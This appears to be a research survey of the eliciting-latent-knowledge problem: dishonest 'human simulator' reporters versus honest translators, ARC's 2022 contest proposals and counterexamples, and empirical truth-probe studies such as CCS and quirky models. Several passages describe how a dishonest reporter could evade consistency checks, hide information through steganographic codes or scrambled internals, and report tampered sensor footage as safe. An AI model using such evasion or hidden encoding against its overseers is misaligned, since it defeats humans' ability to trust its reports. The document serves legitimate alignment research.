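If some labels are wrong, adding more labels can push training towards the simulator. Suppose that one label in a thousand is wrong because the video fooled the labeller. The simulator reproduces these mistakes, while the translator gives the true answer and is penalised for it. If the translator allows for a one-in-a-thousand chance of a wrong label, each mistake adds about 10 bits to its description length, the measure used for probes. If training otherwise favoured the translator by 5,000 bits, 500 mistakes would cancel that preference. This would take half a million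 examples, and any further examples would increasingly favour the simulator. Random labelling errors don't have this effect because neither reporter can predict them.

Christiano and colleagues suggest several ways to limit the damage from label errors. The loss could penalise an answer only when a person is confident that some alternative is better. A second AI could point out how the labeller might be mistaken, and researchers could recheck the few examples that most influence the reporter's behaviour. It would also help if the reporter could learn from fewer examples, since 10,000 labels with an error rate well below one in 10,000 would probably contain no mistakes. But they set label errors aside for most of the argument, because even perfect labels wouldn't solve the problem.

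The next step is to find better-informed labellers, such as a person who operates the vault, tries to fool other people, and then says what really happened. Suppose a camera has a hundred software vulnerabilities that a person could think of. The operator exploits number 9, while an observer checks numbers 12, 17 and 90 and finds nothing wrong. A reporter that imitates this observer now gets the label wrong, but one that imitates an observer who checks all hundred gets it right. The second reporter would still miss an attack based on physics that no person understands.

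AI assistants could teach the operators some of that physics. The operators could then label more cases correctly, but gradient descent may acquire knowledge much more efficiently than people and their assistants can through science. In that case the predictor would still represent things that none of the labellers understood. Christiano and colleagues also consider searching directly for the model of the world that predicts best and having people adopt it. That model might have no variable for "diamond", in which case people could use it to label only the video.

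### Penalties on the reporter

If labels can't decide between the two reporters, another part of the training procedure has to. Christiano and colleagues try adding a penalty to the loss:

total loss = error on the questions + λ × penalty

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. With perfect labels, the reporter with the lower penalty wins. They treat the search for a good penalty as a game in which one player proposes a training method and the other looks for a case that defeats it.

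Proposals are judged on the worst case. A proposal fails if there is a single plausible way for the predictor to work under which training would produce a dishonest reporter, even if a real predictor is unlikely to work that way. The failure counts only if the question is about something concrete, the answer is plainly wrong, and the predictor's correct forecasts depend on the fact that the reporter gets wrong. Training the reporter must also add only a little to the resources needed to train the predictor.

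A complexity penalty such as weight decay could favour the translator, because the simulator has to contain a whole model of how people reason, while the translator only has to locate each human concept in the predictor. But the human model has a fixed size. If the predictor grows, or if its concepts move further from human ones, the translator may have to grow too, eventually becoming larger than the simulator. For example, a translator can count the people in a room with a short rule if the predictor represents solid bodies. It needs a longer rule if the predictor represents molecules, and longer ones still for atoms and then physical fields. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that this example isn't realistic and that physics doesn't have endless layers.

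A more precise version of the argument uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch between live and dead according to fixed rules about their neighbours. Five live cells in the right arrangement form a glider, which travels diagonally. The people in this imagined world see only how many cells are live in each large block of the grid. They have a concept of a thing of size 5 that moves diagonally, but they have never seen its shape. The predictor represents every cell. To report a glider, the translator must store its exact cell pattern and search for it. The simulator needs only the people's rules about how such things move and where they come from. If the objects had a million cells instead of five, the stored pattern would grow in proportion (unless it was regular enough to compress), while the rules for motion might hardly change.

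No feasible training method could find a translator of unlimited complexity, but the problem may still be soluble if the translator's complexity is limited relative to the predictor's. A translator with 0.1 per cent of the predictor's complexity grows without limit as predictors grow, but it never adds much to the total. There is some reason to expect such a limit if "what the predictor knows" means only the information it uses to lower its own loss. The translator then has to follow that part of the predictor's computation and connect it with the human model, and it might not need much else.

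Such a limit makes a practical solution conceivable, but it doesn't make the complexity penalty work. If the human simulator needs a billion parameters, a translator at 0.1 per cent of the predictor's size is larger than the simulator once the predictor has more than a trillion. Finding the translator may also take a lot of compute, even if running it takes little.

Penalising computation time has a similar problem. The simulator has to do human inference for every question, whereas the translator can look up results that the predictor has already computed. But if the predictor has 10¹³ variables, the translator might have to look at a great many of them, and human inference might be quick on the training examples. Harder examples don't necessarily help, because some, such as an encrypted message, would defeat both reporters. Christiano and colleagues consider this counterexample weaker than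 the one about complexity, and they leave open whether a cleverly chosen dataset could give the translator a lasting speed advantage.

Another proposal is to penalise reliance on downstream parts of the predictor's computation. The simulator needs the predicted video, which the predictor computes last. Suppose a robber takes the diamond behind a fake screen, and the screen rips an hour later. The translator can report that the diamond is gone as soon as the predictor has computed the theft. The simulator needs the rest of the video to determine whether a viewer would notice. The penalty therefore counts all the computation needed to produce the activations the reporter reads, as well as the reporter's own computation.

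This can backfire when a reporter can work out what people will believe before it can work out what is true. A robber might first make the camera permanently show a safe diamond, then steal the diamond only if nobody can find out. Once the tampering is complete, viewers are certain to see nothing wrong, but the theft is still uncertain. A reporter under pressure to stop early could learn to answer "yes, it is in the room" as soon as it can establish either that the diamond will be safe or that people will think so. On easy training examples, this shortcut loses no accuracy and saves time.

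The simulator also works with a wide range of predictors, since it only needs to find the video in each. The translator depends on the details of a particular predictor. It might report a diamond when the 38th and 187th variables are equal, which would be nonsense in any other predictor. So a penalty could grow with the logarithm of the number of predictors for which a reporter gives plausible answers. A simulator could avoid this penalty by storing a description of one predictor, making a quick spot check, and outputting nonsense if the check fails, so that it works with only that predictor. The description would take few parameters if the predictor is simple to describe. Even an enormous model of physics can be simple to describe, because the same short laws apply to every atom.

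Finally, a penalty can compare a reporter's answers across many inputs. Christiano and colleagues give an example in which a robber tries to steal the diamond. Usually, the vault has a 1 per cent chance of stopping the theft and a 1 per cent chance of tampering with the sensors so that nothing seems to have happened. Some action sequences, however, contain an odd pattern of memory access that can corrupt the camera. For these sequences, the predictor represents the mechanism and puts the chance of tampering at 49 per cent. People can see the pattern but don't understand it, so they still say 1 per cent.

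The predictor therefore gives the diamond about a 50 per cent chance of looking safe, while people give it about 2 per cent. The simulator combines the predictor's video with a person's explanation of it. A person who sees the diamond looking safe considers a real defence and tampering equally likely, so the simulator reports each in about 25 per cent of cases. It almost never reports both, because one is enough to explain the video. If the two were independent, they would occur together about 6 per cent of the time. The translator reports tampering in 49 per cent of cases and a successful defence in 1 per cent, without this negative correlation. A checker could therefore penalise suspicious negative correlations.

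But a dishonest reporter could make the same checks in advance. It would start from the simulator's answers, look for correlations that a checker would find suspicious, and adjust the answers to remove them. To do this, it must know where people's expectations about the video are wrong. That seems to require running the predictor many times, but a much smaller model might be enough. If the predictor is a trillion times the size of the human model, a model only twice the size of the human model could expose many human errors with negligible extra computation. Christiano and colleagues describe this argument as far from conclusive and think that some consistency check could still give honest translation a large advantage.

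### How likely the bad case is

These counterexamples don't show how often training would produce a human simulator. Most of them depend on a predictor that is far larger than the human model and represents the world very differently. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary training on easy questions may generalise honestly and that the mismatch may never arise. The predictor has already inferred what is happening, and using its results might be the most natural way to answer.

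The reply is strongest for simple reporters. If one neuron or one direction in the activations represents "the diamond is in the room", then T is tiny, and a linear probe with 4,097 weights is too small to contain a model of human reasoning. The probe could still find a direction that represents "a person would think the diamond is in the room" instead. A predictor that forecasts people's behaviour may well have such a direction. Language models are trained on text that people wrote, and representing common beliefs as well as facts helps to predict that text. A larger reporter could also reuse the predictor's knowledge of people, which would leave the simulator even less to learn. Blocking that reuse isn't a full solution, because the reporter could learn to imitate people by itself.

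Christiano and colleagues defend the worst-case standard because a method that works for human-level systems might fail soon afterwards, with little warning and little time to replace it. They also find it quicker to test ideas on paper than on networks. Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50 per cent, and the chance of major progress within a year at 25 per cent. Until a solution is found, they recommend training many reporters with different data and penalties, and treating an action as suspect if any of them reports tampering. A reporter that fails on hard cases probably answers as a person would, so an alarm that no person would have raised deserves attention. This reasoning fails if training rewards any of the reporters for raising alarms or for differing from the others.

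In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) held a contest that drew 197 proposals and paid out $274,000, while other researchers began to test truth-reporting probes on trained networks. By November ARC had moved almost entirely to one approach from the original work. *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes this approach, which is to find out why the predictor forecasts a safe-looking diamond in cases without tampering, and then check whether the same explanation holds for a new case. This would avoid the choice between two reporters that give the same answers, but it needs a precise definition of an explanation and a computationally practical way to find one.

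In the same post, ARC judged that the models of the time didn't pose hard instances of ELK. For small test environments, such as a grid in which a robot protects a diamond from a thief, ARC saw very little reason to expect the simulator to be easier to learn than the translator, so ordinary training on labels should work. ARC also warned that in some cases where explanations are hard to find, gradient descent might be unable to learn the translator even with correct labels for every situation. If so, improving the selection of reporters wouldn't help.

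ARC recognised from the start that if nobody tried to rob the vault during training, a clever new defence would be as unusual as tampering, so checking for unusual explanations could flag both. A former ARC researcher, in a post titled *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, expects constant false alarms, perhaps even when a robber brings a different kind of drill, and reports that ARC had nothing close to a working algorithm. A separate 2025 paper with the same title tested the general approach on language models and found that it may be useful where the stakes are low, but probably needs advances before high-stakes use.

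The Alignment Research Center's *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* says that by October 2024 ARC had given up most of the approaches from 2021. A more recent ARC overview, *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, gives only its author's own views. It lists anomaly detection as an optional part of the programme that is mostly on hold, and says that nobody has yet turned the hope behind it into a mathematically well-defined conjecture.

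## The 2022 proposals to restrict what the reporter sees or says

In January and February 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) held a contest for training methods that would produce the direct translator even in the worst case. To win a prize, a proposal had to survive every counterexample that ARC had listed by then. ARC awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000, totalling $250,000, and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each. It had offered up to $50,000 for a single proposal. ARC's *ELK prize results* sorts about 90 per cent of the 197 proposals into families and describes a new counterexample for each family. Like the 2021 counterexamples, these are arguments on paper and don't show how often a method would fail.

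Most of the prize-winning ideas change what the reporter can read or what people do with its answers. Four years later, Friedl and colleagues proved a theorem that explains why rewarding correct answers isn't enough. Suppose the labels are always right during training, but the process that produced them would make mistakes on some other inputs. A training method that has no preference among reporters that do equally well in training may then produce one that imitates the labelling process. The theorem doesn't cover methods that do have a preference, such as one for reporters that read very little of the predictor.

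### Reading fewer activations

The human simulator needs the predicted observations, while the direct translator needs the intermediate results that the predictor used to compute them. A reporter with access to only a few activations might be able to translate them but not work out what a person would see.

The Game of Life example from Christiano and colleagues is the best case for restricting what the reporter sees. To tell whether a glider is at a certain place and time, the translator checks a patch of nine cells. The simulator needs the total that the human observer sees for the whole block, which depends on a million cells, so a reporter limited to the nine cells couldn't simulate the observer.

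This works because the predictor stores each cell in a known place, so researchers can fix a small set of activations for each question in advance. ARC's counterexample is a predictor that keeps a list of claims about the world in some internal language. A claim's position depends on which other facts the predictor recorded first. "The diamond has left the room" might be entry 12 for one video and entry 4,000 for another, so no small fixed set of activations would reliably include it.

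If the reporter can choose what to read as it goes, with a penalty for each activation it reads, it can find the claim wherever it is. But this reintroduces the problem of the robber who rigs the camera before deciding whether to steal the diamond. The reporter can need fewer activations to work out what viewers will believe than to work out the truth, so the penalty favours the dishonest answer.

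Some entrants replaced the count with a reconstructor, a second model that receives the same activations as the reporter and tries to predict the video from them. Training penalizes the reporter whenever the reconstructor succeeds. ARC raised the same kind of objection to this proposal. A reporter may be able to determine that nothing in the video will alarm a viewer using activations that reveal less about the video than the ones it would need to establish the truth.

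A third option is to give each of many reporters a random subset of the activations, in the hope that some subsets allow translation but not simulation. This fails if the simulator needs far fewer activations than the translator. Suppose the translator needs 1,000 particular activations and the simulator needs 10 others. For one subset in a hundred to contain all 1,000, the subsets must include about 99.5 per cent of all activations. About 95 per cent of the subsets that allow translation then also allow simulation. If the predictor stores a second copy of each of those 10 activations, and the simulator can use either copy, this rises to about 99.98 per cent. A very large set of reporters would still include a few that could only translate, and better ways of choosing the subsets might add more. ARC expected the same kind of counterexample to apply to such refinements.

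Hiding random parts of the data from the reporter has a similar weakness. The simulator may no longer have enough information to determine whether the labeller saw a decisive clue, such as the edge of a photograph over the lens. But it can still predict the most likely label, using the fact that people label only the cases they feel sure about.

### Compressing the predictor's state

Adam Jermyn and Nicholas Schiefer, and separately an entrant known only as "P", proposed to have another model rewrite the predictor's state before the reporter sees it. This compressor turns the state H into a shorter summary Z, which must still be enough to answer a large set of questions S. Training minimises

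error on S + λ × penalty

where the penalty is either the size of Z or the success of a reconstructor that tries to recover the observations from Z. Unlike a subset of activations, Z can combine information from anywhere in the predictor. If it contains the facts but not the video, the reporter can answer honestly but has little to simulate a viewer with.

But the compressor still sees everything, so it can do the human simulation itself and put only the conclusions into Z. If S contains the single question "Is the diamond in the room?", the true answer and the answer a viewer would give each take one bit. Neither bit is enough to rebuild a video, so neither form of the penalty distinguishes the two answers.

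With a large S, the best dishonest summary is an optimal code for the answers a person would consider possible, given the observations. It can be even shorter than an honest summary because it omits everything in the predictor's state that means nothing to people. But ARC wasn't sure that any compressor could compute this code. The most direct way is to list every possible world, and 100 yes/no questions already allow about 10³⁰ combinations of answers. Some settings allow approximations that take little computation, but it is more pessimistic to assume that one is always available. ARC expected the best compressor in practice to translate in some places and imitate people in others.

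### Similar answers for nearby activations

Sam Marks won a prize for a proposal based on continuity. In his example, a robber raises a screen in front of the camera that shows a film of the undisturbed room. The screen takes one second to go up on the first attempt, and each later attempt takes half as long as the one before. On the tenth attempt it takes about two thousandths of a second, and the whole movement falls between two frames.

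The ninth and tenth attempts are almost the same event, and the translator reports a theft in both. The simulator reports a theft in the first nine and a safe diamond in the tenth. It works backwards from the observation to the world, and the inverse of a continuous function can have sudden jumps. Training could therefore look for pairs of states H and H′ that lie close together and penalise the difference

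|r(H, q) − r(H′, q)|

on questions whose answers ought to change gradually, such as the position of an object.

This assumes that nearby activations describe similar worlds. If the predictor describes the world in sentences, inserting the word "not" changes the state only slightly but can reverse its meaning. An honest translation then has to change abruptly, and a simulator's answers may change more smoothly. Researchers could train the predictor to use a more continuous representation, but there might not be one, because small physical differences can also have large effects. For example, a ball with slightly too little momentum hits the rim of a table and falls back, while a slightly faster one clears it. ARC found no definition of continuity that reliably favoured the translator.

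For a linear probe, the penalty adds little to weight decay. The probe's scores on two activations can differ by at most the length of its weight vector w times the distance between the activations, so small weights already make the probe smooth. A probe for what a viewer would believe can also have small weights.

### Answers that a second model can use

When two different events produce the same video, the simulator gives the same answers for both, while the translator may give different ones. Several entrants therefore proposed rewarding answers that vary with the predictor's state. A dishonest reporter can earn this reward by using the state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the worlds a viewer would consider possible. Its answers then vary a great deal, but the variation is unrelated to what happened.

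The largest group of prize-winning proposals asked for useful variation instead. A second model, called the auxiliary model, receives the reporter's answers and tries to guess the predictor's activations. The reporter earns a reward if the guess is good. In terms of usable information, the reward is I_V(A → H), where A is the set of answers and V contains the auxiliary models that training could find. Randomly chosen answers do depend on H, but a model with limited computation may be unable to work backwards from them. An honest statement that the robber left through the roof tells it something about H straight away. (Methods from 2026 that rebuild activations from text use a related training signal.)

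Other versions had the auxiliary model predict later observations, or attack or defend the sensors. In one prize-winning design, the predictor itself has to forecast the second half of the video by questioning the reporter. The predictor could get around this by asking what the input was and working out the forecast from scratch. Penalizing long or unpredictable answers would make that harder, but might make the forecasts less accurate.

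Making the answers useful to a person works less well. The simulator already takes the whole predicted video into account, and it describes a world that works the way people expect. Such a description is more helpful than the truth to someone who uses ordinary human reasoning to predict what the camera will show.

Another proposal lets the predictor pass part of its work to a model that reasons like a person, with the reporter translating in both directions. A plain simulator saves no computation this way, since it has already done the human reasoning. But a dishonest reporter could describe an imaginary scene, almost unrelated to the vault, in which a computer runs a calculation that the predictor needs. The human-like model would then work out the result.

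### Steganography

The auxiliary model and the reporter can also develop a private code through steganography, which hides information in ordinary-looking messages. "The diamond is in the room" and "The room contains the diamond" mean the same thing, so the choice between them can carry one bit about the predictor's activations. Ten such choices in a paragraph can carry ten bits without changing what any sentence means. The auxiliary model learns the code during training because it improves both models' scores.

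The reporter can convey more information through its answers to questions that people can't answer themselves. If the true answer to such a question is "yes" nine times out of ten, an honest answer carries about 0.47 bits on average, while an arbitrary answer can carry a full bit. Over 1,000 questions, arbitrary answers can therefore convey 1,000 bits, compared with about 470 for honest ones. ARC considered these channels almost always available and gave only honourable mentions to proposals that ignored them.

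The prize-winning proposals tried to close these loopholes. One approach allows only a few possible answers, such as yes and no. Another rewrites each answer before the auxiliary model sees it. In Hoagy Cunningham's entry, described in *elk sub note taking in internal rollouts*, a system writes notes to itself while it plans, and a "Synonymizer" rewords them without changing their meaning. Cunningham suggested starting by prompting GPT-3, a 2020 language model, to restate paragraphs. Rewriting removes a code based on word order or phrasing but leaves false claims intact, so entrants also proposed consistency checks to stop a reporter from inventing the answer to each unanswerable question separately.

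The harder form of steganography passes such checks. The reporter chooses among complete, consistent stories that fit everything people can observe, and encodes information in that choice rather than in the wording. For example, almost any account of events on the dark side of the moon agrees with what the cameras in the vault show. Researchers can avoid questions that are so obviously irrelevant, but they can't avoid asking about the details of a possible theft. If a robber could have entered by any of eight doors without leaving a trace, the reporter's choice of door can encode three bits. The observations may also leave open whether anyone tampered with the camera, so the reporter can use even its answer to that question, the most important one, to encode information.

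ARC treated the existence of an efficient code of this kind as a substantial extra assumption, and awarded prizes to proposals that only this counterexample defeated. Cunningham responded to it by proposing to train several systems and have one read another's notes. The systems should agree on what English means, but their private codes are arbitrary and will probably differ, so the reader couldn't use the hidden information. Cunningham expected the codes to converge eventually if the swapping continued, but hoped the swapping would at least reduce how much the systems could hide. Honest notes may also lose too much detail. If a system performs poorly whenever it relies on its notes, its behavior in those cases reveals little about how it behaves when it doesn't rely on them.

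Some entrants proposed penalising a reporter if a second model could use its internal activations to predict human behaviour. This should catch a simulator, which contains a model of human reasoning. ARC's counterexample is a simulator whose internals are scrambled so that it still gives the right answers but no other model can make use of them. Scrambling makes the simulator more complex, but it may still be simpler than the translator.

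### Changing the predictor's state and asking again

In the last row of the SmartVault table, the robber tampered with the camera undetectably and nobody could supply a correct label. Abram Demski's prize-winning proposal would create such cases with a known answer. Demski (2022), in *ELK Thought Dump*, requires a reporter to do more than answer questions. It must also be able to modify the predictor so that the predictor reasons as if an answer were different. In the version that ARC describes, training works as follows:

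1. Take an ordinary example and let a person question the reporter about it.
2. Choose a question and a different answer, such as "no" to "Is the diamond in the room?"
3. Find the smallest change to the predictor's state that makes the reporter give that answer.
4. Recompute everything in the predictor that depends on the changed part.
5. Put further questions to the reporter and have the person judge whether the new answers are plausible.

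The reporter answers each question separately, without being told about the change. Suppose the person specifies that the diamond is gone but the video still shows it. A simulator that looks only at the video will answer that the diamond is in the room, and training can penalise that answer because the person already knows the truth. The label comes from the person's instruction, so the scene can be far too complicated for anyone to judge from the footage.

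Demski gave a counterexample in the same post. A bad reporter could reserve one section of the predictor's state for notes about requested changes, then simulate a person who had been told about them. ARC adds that searching for the smallest change makes this worse, because writing "the diamond is gone" in the reserved section may alter far fewer activations than changing everything the predictor represents about the diamond, and the reporter's answers will still all be consistent with the theft.

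Demski noticed that such a reporter would look suspicious because it would check the same place whatever the question, and asked whether this could repair the proposal. However, the reporter could scatter its notes over many places. Random noise might erase the notes, but the reporter could protect them by repeating each bit. If a genuine change alters 10,000 activations, a 20-bit note with 100 copies of each bit is still a smaller change, since it alters at most 2,000. Noise that corrupts one copy in five would almost never corrupt most of the copies of a bit. The noise might also disturb the honest translator more than this reporter, because the translator depends on the details of the state.

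A variant of the proposal discussed later uses two reporters, one to make the change and the other to answer the questions. The second wouldn't know the first one's code. But training would have to penalise both for a wrong answer, since nobody could tell which was at fault, and they might converge on a shared code. A compressor between the two could remove notes irrelevant to the questions in S. That would make hiding a message harder, but joint training would then favour messages that survive compression.

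A more basic difficulty arises if each answer depends on activations throughout the predictor. In that case, there may be no small change that removes the diamond and leaves unrelated facts alone, and even an honest reporter would produce strange results.

### Where the predictor would have to store its information

The proposals make different assumptions about the predictor's state:

| Proposal | What has to be true of the predictor |
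|---|---|
| Fixed set of activations | It stores the answer to a given question in the same few places every time |
| Activations chosen while reading | The truth takes fewer activations to establish than what people will believe |
| Random subsets | The translator needs few activations, and the observations aren't stored in many places |
| Compression | Facts are easier to copy from the state than human conclusions are to compute |
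| Continuity | Nearby states describe similar worlds |
| Auxiliary model | True answers reveal more about the state than any code that training can find |
| Interventions | A small change can alter one fact, and its consequences follow when the predictor recomputes |

Transformers partly meet the first condition. A linear probe uses the same weights at the same layer for every input, which would be useless if the network moved its features around between inputs. The token position can still vary, and a probe that learns where to attend is already choosing part of its input. The number of activations is also a poor measure of how much a linear probe reads. In superposition, a feature is a direction spread over many activations, so a probe may need all 4,096 of them to measure one feature. It would be better to limit the number of directions the probe reads than the number of activations.

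Withholding the observations from a reporter is much harder. For a language model, the observations are the text, and the injectivity theorem of Nikolaou and colleagues implies that a single activation at the last position almost surely determines all of it. Restricting the reporter to one position at one layer therefore makes it harder for the reporter to simulate the reader, but doesn't rule it out. A reporter given only a summary of a few bits couldn't recover the text, but the compressor that writes the summary could still simulate the reader.

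The residual stream also makes interventions easy to attempt, since researchers can add a direction at one layer and let the later layers recompute. If the direction represents what a viewer would believe, adding it should change the network's predictions about what people say but not about where the diamond goes next. Researchers could check for that difference without a label for the original scene.

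## Tests of truth-reporting probes on easy and hard questions, 2022 to 2024

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to build truth probes for real language models, whereas the contest entries were arguments about imaginary predictors. They trained their probe without labels, because labels contain the labellers' mistakes, and relied instead on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

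### Training on consistency instead of labels

The method is called contrast-consistent search (CCS). It starts from yes/no questions and answers each one both ways, which gives a pair of texts such as "Is Sydney the capital of Australia? Yes" and the same question followed by "No". The network processes both texts, and the researchers take the activation at the last token of each. The most obvious difference between the two activations is the final word. To remove it, they subtract the average "Yes" activation from all the "Yes" activations and do the same for "No". A linear probe then turns the two activations into p⁺ and p⁻, the probabilities that the "Yes" text and the "No" text are true. Training minimises the average over all pairs of

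loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term, for consistency, is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. A probe could achieve that by always outputting 0.5, so the second term, for confidence, pushes the smaller probability towards zero.

| p⁺ ("Yes") | p⁻ ("No") | Consistency | Confidence | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
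| 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 0.02 | 0.98 | 0 | 0.0004 | 0.0004 |
| 0.98 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.0004 | 0.0004 |

To answer a question, the probe averages p⁺ and 1 − p⁻. The third row gives 0.15, which counts as "no". Training can't determine which end of the direction means "true", because the last two rows give opposite answers with the same loss. Burns and colleagues scored each probe both ways and kept the better result, so no probe could score below 50 per cent.

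"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" tested six models on ten datasets, including film reviews, news topics and common-sense questions. Contrast-consistent search (CCS), a probe trained without labels, answered 71.2 per cent of questions correctly on average. The models' own answers, adjusted for a bias towards one of the two labels, were right 67.2 per cent of the time, and logistic regression, a linear probe trained on correct labels, reached 83.7 per cent. These averages exclude one model that had been trained on nine of the ten datasets. On GPT-J, the only model tested with the decoder-only design that most current language models use, CCS reached 61.7 per cent and the labelled probe 78.1 per cent. The activations therefore contained a good deal of information about the correct answers that CCS didn't find.

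Burns and colleagues also put a series of wrongly answered questions in front of the real one. This lowered the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, while the accuracy of the CCS probe rose from 82.1 to 83.8 per cent. Most of the other models hardly reacted to the prefix. The unfamiliar prompt, rather than imitation of the errors, may have caused the drop, because a series of correctly answered questions had a similar effect on the models. The result therefore does not establish that the probe could read the truth while the model wrote something false.

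### Other features that satisfy the loss

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the loss is not specific to truth, because a probe can minimize it by tracking any yes/no property of a question, such as whether it has an even number of letters. If the probe outputs p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 when the property holds, and the reverse when it doesn't, the two outputs always add up to one and the smaller is always zero, so the loss is zero.

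A second theorem covers probes with outputs between 0 and 1. Any such probe can be converted into one that gives any chosen set of answers and has the same loss, by replacing p⁺ with 1 − p⁺ and p⁻ with 1 − p⁻ wherever the probe disagrees with those answers. The proof requires a small change to the confidence term, which rewards outputs near 0 but not outputs near 1. For instance, reversing the third row of the table gives 0.9 and 0.2, which raises the term from 0.01 to 0.04. Farquhar and colleagues instead use the smallest of p⁺, p⁻, 1 − p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, which makes the term 0.01 in both cases.

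The theorems cover all possible probes, and a linear probe can't compute every property. But a linear probe with 4,096 inputs and 600 training pairs can fit almost any assignment of answers to the questions, just as it can fit random labels. Which assignment it learns depends on which features stand out in the activations.

Farquhar and colleagues gave film reviews to Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, and ended each prompt with a distraction, either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random. Accuracy on whether the review was positive fell to 50 per cent for CCS and two other methods that use no labels. Many of the CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting weights, had learned to distinguish "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly.

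Farquhar and colleagues next replaced the random word with the opinion of a character called Alice, placed after the review. The probes now predicted Alice's opinion and ignored the review, though the researchers point out that the probes might have detected only whether Alice's word matched the word at the end of the prompt. T5-FLAN-XXL, a model further trained to follow instructions, showed the same effect only when the prompt repeated Alice's view several times.

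In a subtler version, the prompt explained that Alice dislikes capitalism and gives wrong answers about companies, then asked about a new text without giving her opinion of it. Almost half of the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answer when the text was about a company, and most were accurate on other topics. The other two methods mostly gave the right answer. Logistic regression with labels worked well throughout, but Farquhar and colleagues report its accuracy on the training examples, which is weak evidence for a probe with so many input dimensions.

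The consistency term may not have contributed much. Burns and colleagues also tried using the direction along which the differences between paired activations vary most, and this reached 70.1 per cent, about one point below CCS. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) attributes the weakness of CCS to its assumption that knowledge is the next most prominent difference within each pair after subtracting the averages has removed the most prominent one.

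Burns had suggested dealing with this by listing the few truth-like features in a model and working out which one represents the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that there are only a few, because a language model may represent the beliefs of many political groups, cultures and famous people, and each set of beliefs can be as consistent as the truth. Adding more rules of logic to the loss would therefore not exclude them. This is the human simulator problem with many people to simulate instead of one.

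### Negated statements

Probes trained on labelled statements can also fail when those statements are negated. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, trained small neural networks on activations from LLaMA 30B, using labelled statements about animals, cities, chemical elements and similar topics. On a topic left out of training, these probes were right 69 to 97 per cent of the time. They then negated the test statements, turning "The earth orbits the sun" into "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Accuracy on negated statements about science and companies fell to between 37 and 56 per cent, and five of the six results were worse than guessing. A probe that responds to "earth" and "orbits the sun" occurring together would make this error, because it gives both sentences the same score.

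Adding the affirmative versions of the test statements to the training set, along with 550 negated statements from the other topic, raised accuracy only to between 53 and 63 per cent. CCS did no better, at 50 to 57 per cent. Its probes usually achieved a low loss by detecting which sentence of the pair contained the negation. The CCS probes for which Levinstein and Herrmann give detailed figures could do this because they had a hidden layer, so the result doesn't carry over directly to linear probes. Once the averages are subtracted, a linear probe has the same mean score on both halves of the training pairs, so it can't score every affirmative sentence high and every negated one low.

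Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler replied in *Truth is universal* (2024) by training on affirmative and negated statements together. Their classifier separates simple true and false statements with 94 per cent accuracy and detects more complex lies with 95 per cent accuracy. The choice of layer also matters. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes of layers 4 to 10 trained on affirmative statements had an AUROC of about 0 on negated ones, meaning they ranked nearly every false statement above the true ones. Probes of the middle layers trained the same way worked on both affirmative and negated statements. Levinstein and Herrmann had used only layers near the end of a 60-layer model.

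Another objection was that even an accurate probe may not report what the network believes. Someone who always bets against an uncle's bad stock tips can make accurate forecasts from them, but those forecasts aren't what the uncle believes. Likewise, a probe's output counts as the network's belief only if there is evidence that the network uses it. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) provides some evidence of this. Moving a premise's activation along a truth direction also shifted a related conclusion's position along it, so the direction plays some part in the network's inferences. However, the probes' outputs also changed in response to irrelevant context.

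### Alice, Bob and harder questions

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) tested probes on questions harder than their training examples while the model itself was giving wrong answers, which none of the experiments above did. They fine-tuned eight language models separately on each of 12 datasets, producing 96 "quirky" models. Each one answers correctly when the name "Alice" is in the prompt and follows a wrong rule when the name is "Bob". For addition, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high. When asked for a capital, Bob picks the largest city in the region.

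In Alice's prompts the correct answer and the model's output are the same, so a probe trained on them could learn either, but in Bob's prompts the two differ. Mallen and colleagues also ranked the questions by difficulty, for example by the size of the smaller number in a sum. They trained probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. This imitates situations where people can check only easy answers, although the researchers also knew the hard answers and could grade the probes.

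They report the share of a performance gap that a probe recovers:

share recovered = (AUROC of the probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

A probe trained with correct labels on Alice's hard questions scored 0.87, which serves as the ceiling, and one trained to predict Bob's answers set the floor at 0.53. The best probe scored 0.79, about three quarters of the way from the floor to the ceiling.

| Probe, trained on Alice's easy questions | Share recovered on Bob's hard questions |
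|---|---|
| Logistic regression on paired texts | 75% |
| Difference between averages, paired texts | 72% |
| Difference between averages | 69% |
| Logistic regression | 68% |
| CCS | 54% |
| CCS, trained on all of Alice's and Bob's questions | 15% |

When trained on questions of every difficulty and moved from Alice to Bob, the best method recovered 89 per cent, so the harder questions accounted for part of the loss. On Bob's hard questions, the share it recovered ranged from 40 per cent on science questions to 92 per cent on whether a city lies in the northern hemisphere. This range excludes two datasets where the floor and the ceiling were too close together for the share to mean much.

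The last row of the table shows that CCS did much worse when given questions nobody can answer. This weakens the main reason for training without labels, which is that the method can use such questions. The drop fits Farquhar's results, since mixing Alice and Bob adds features that might stand out. But when CCS did well on its training questions, it rarely switched to Bob's answers, whereas probes trained on labels sometimes did, especially in later layers.

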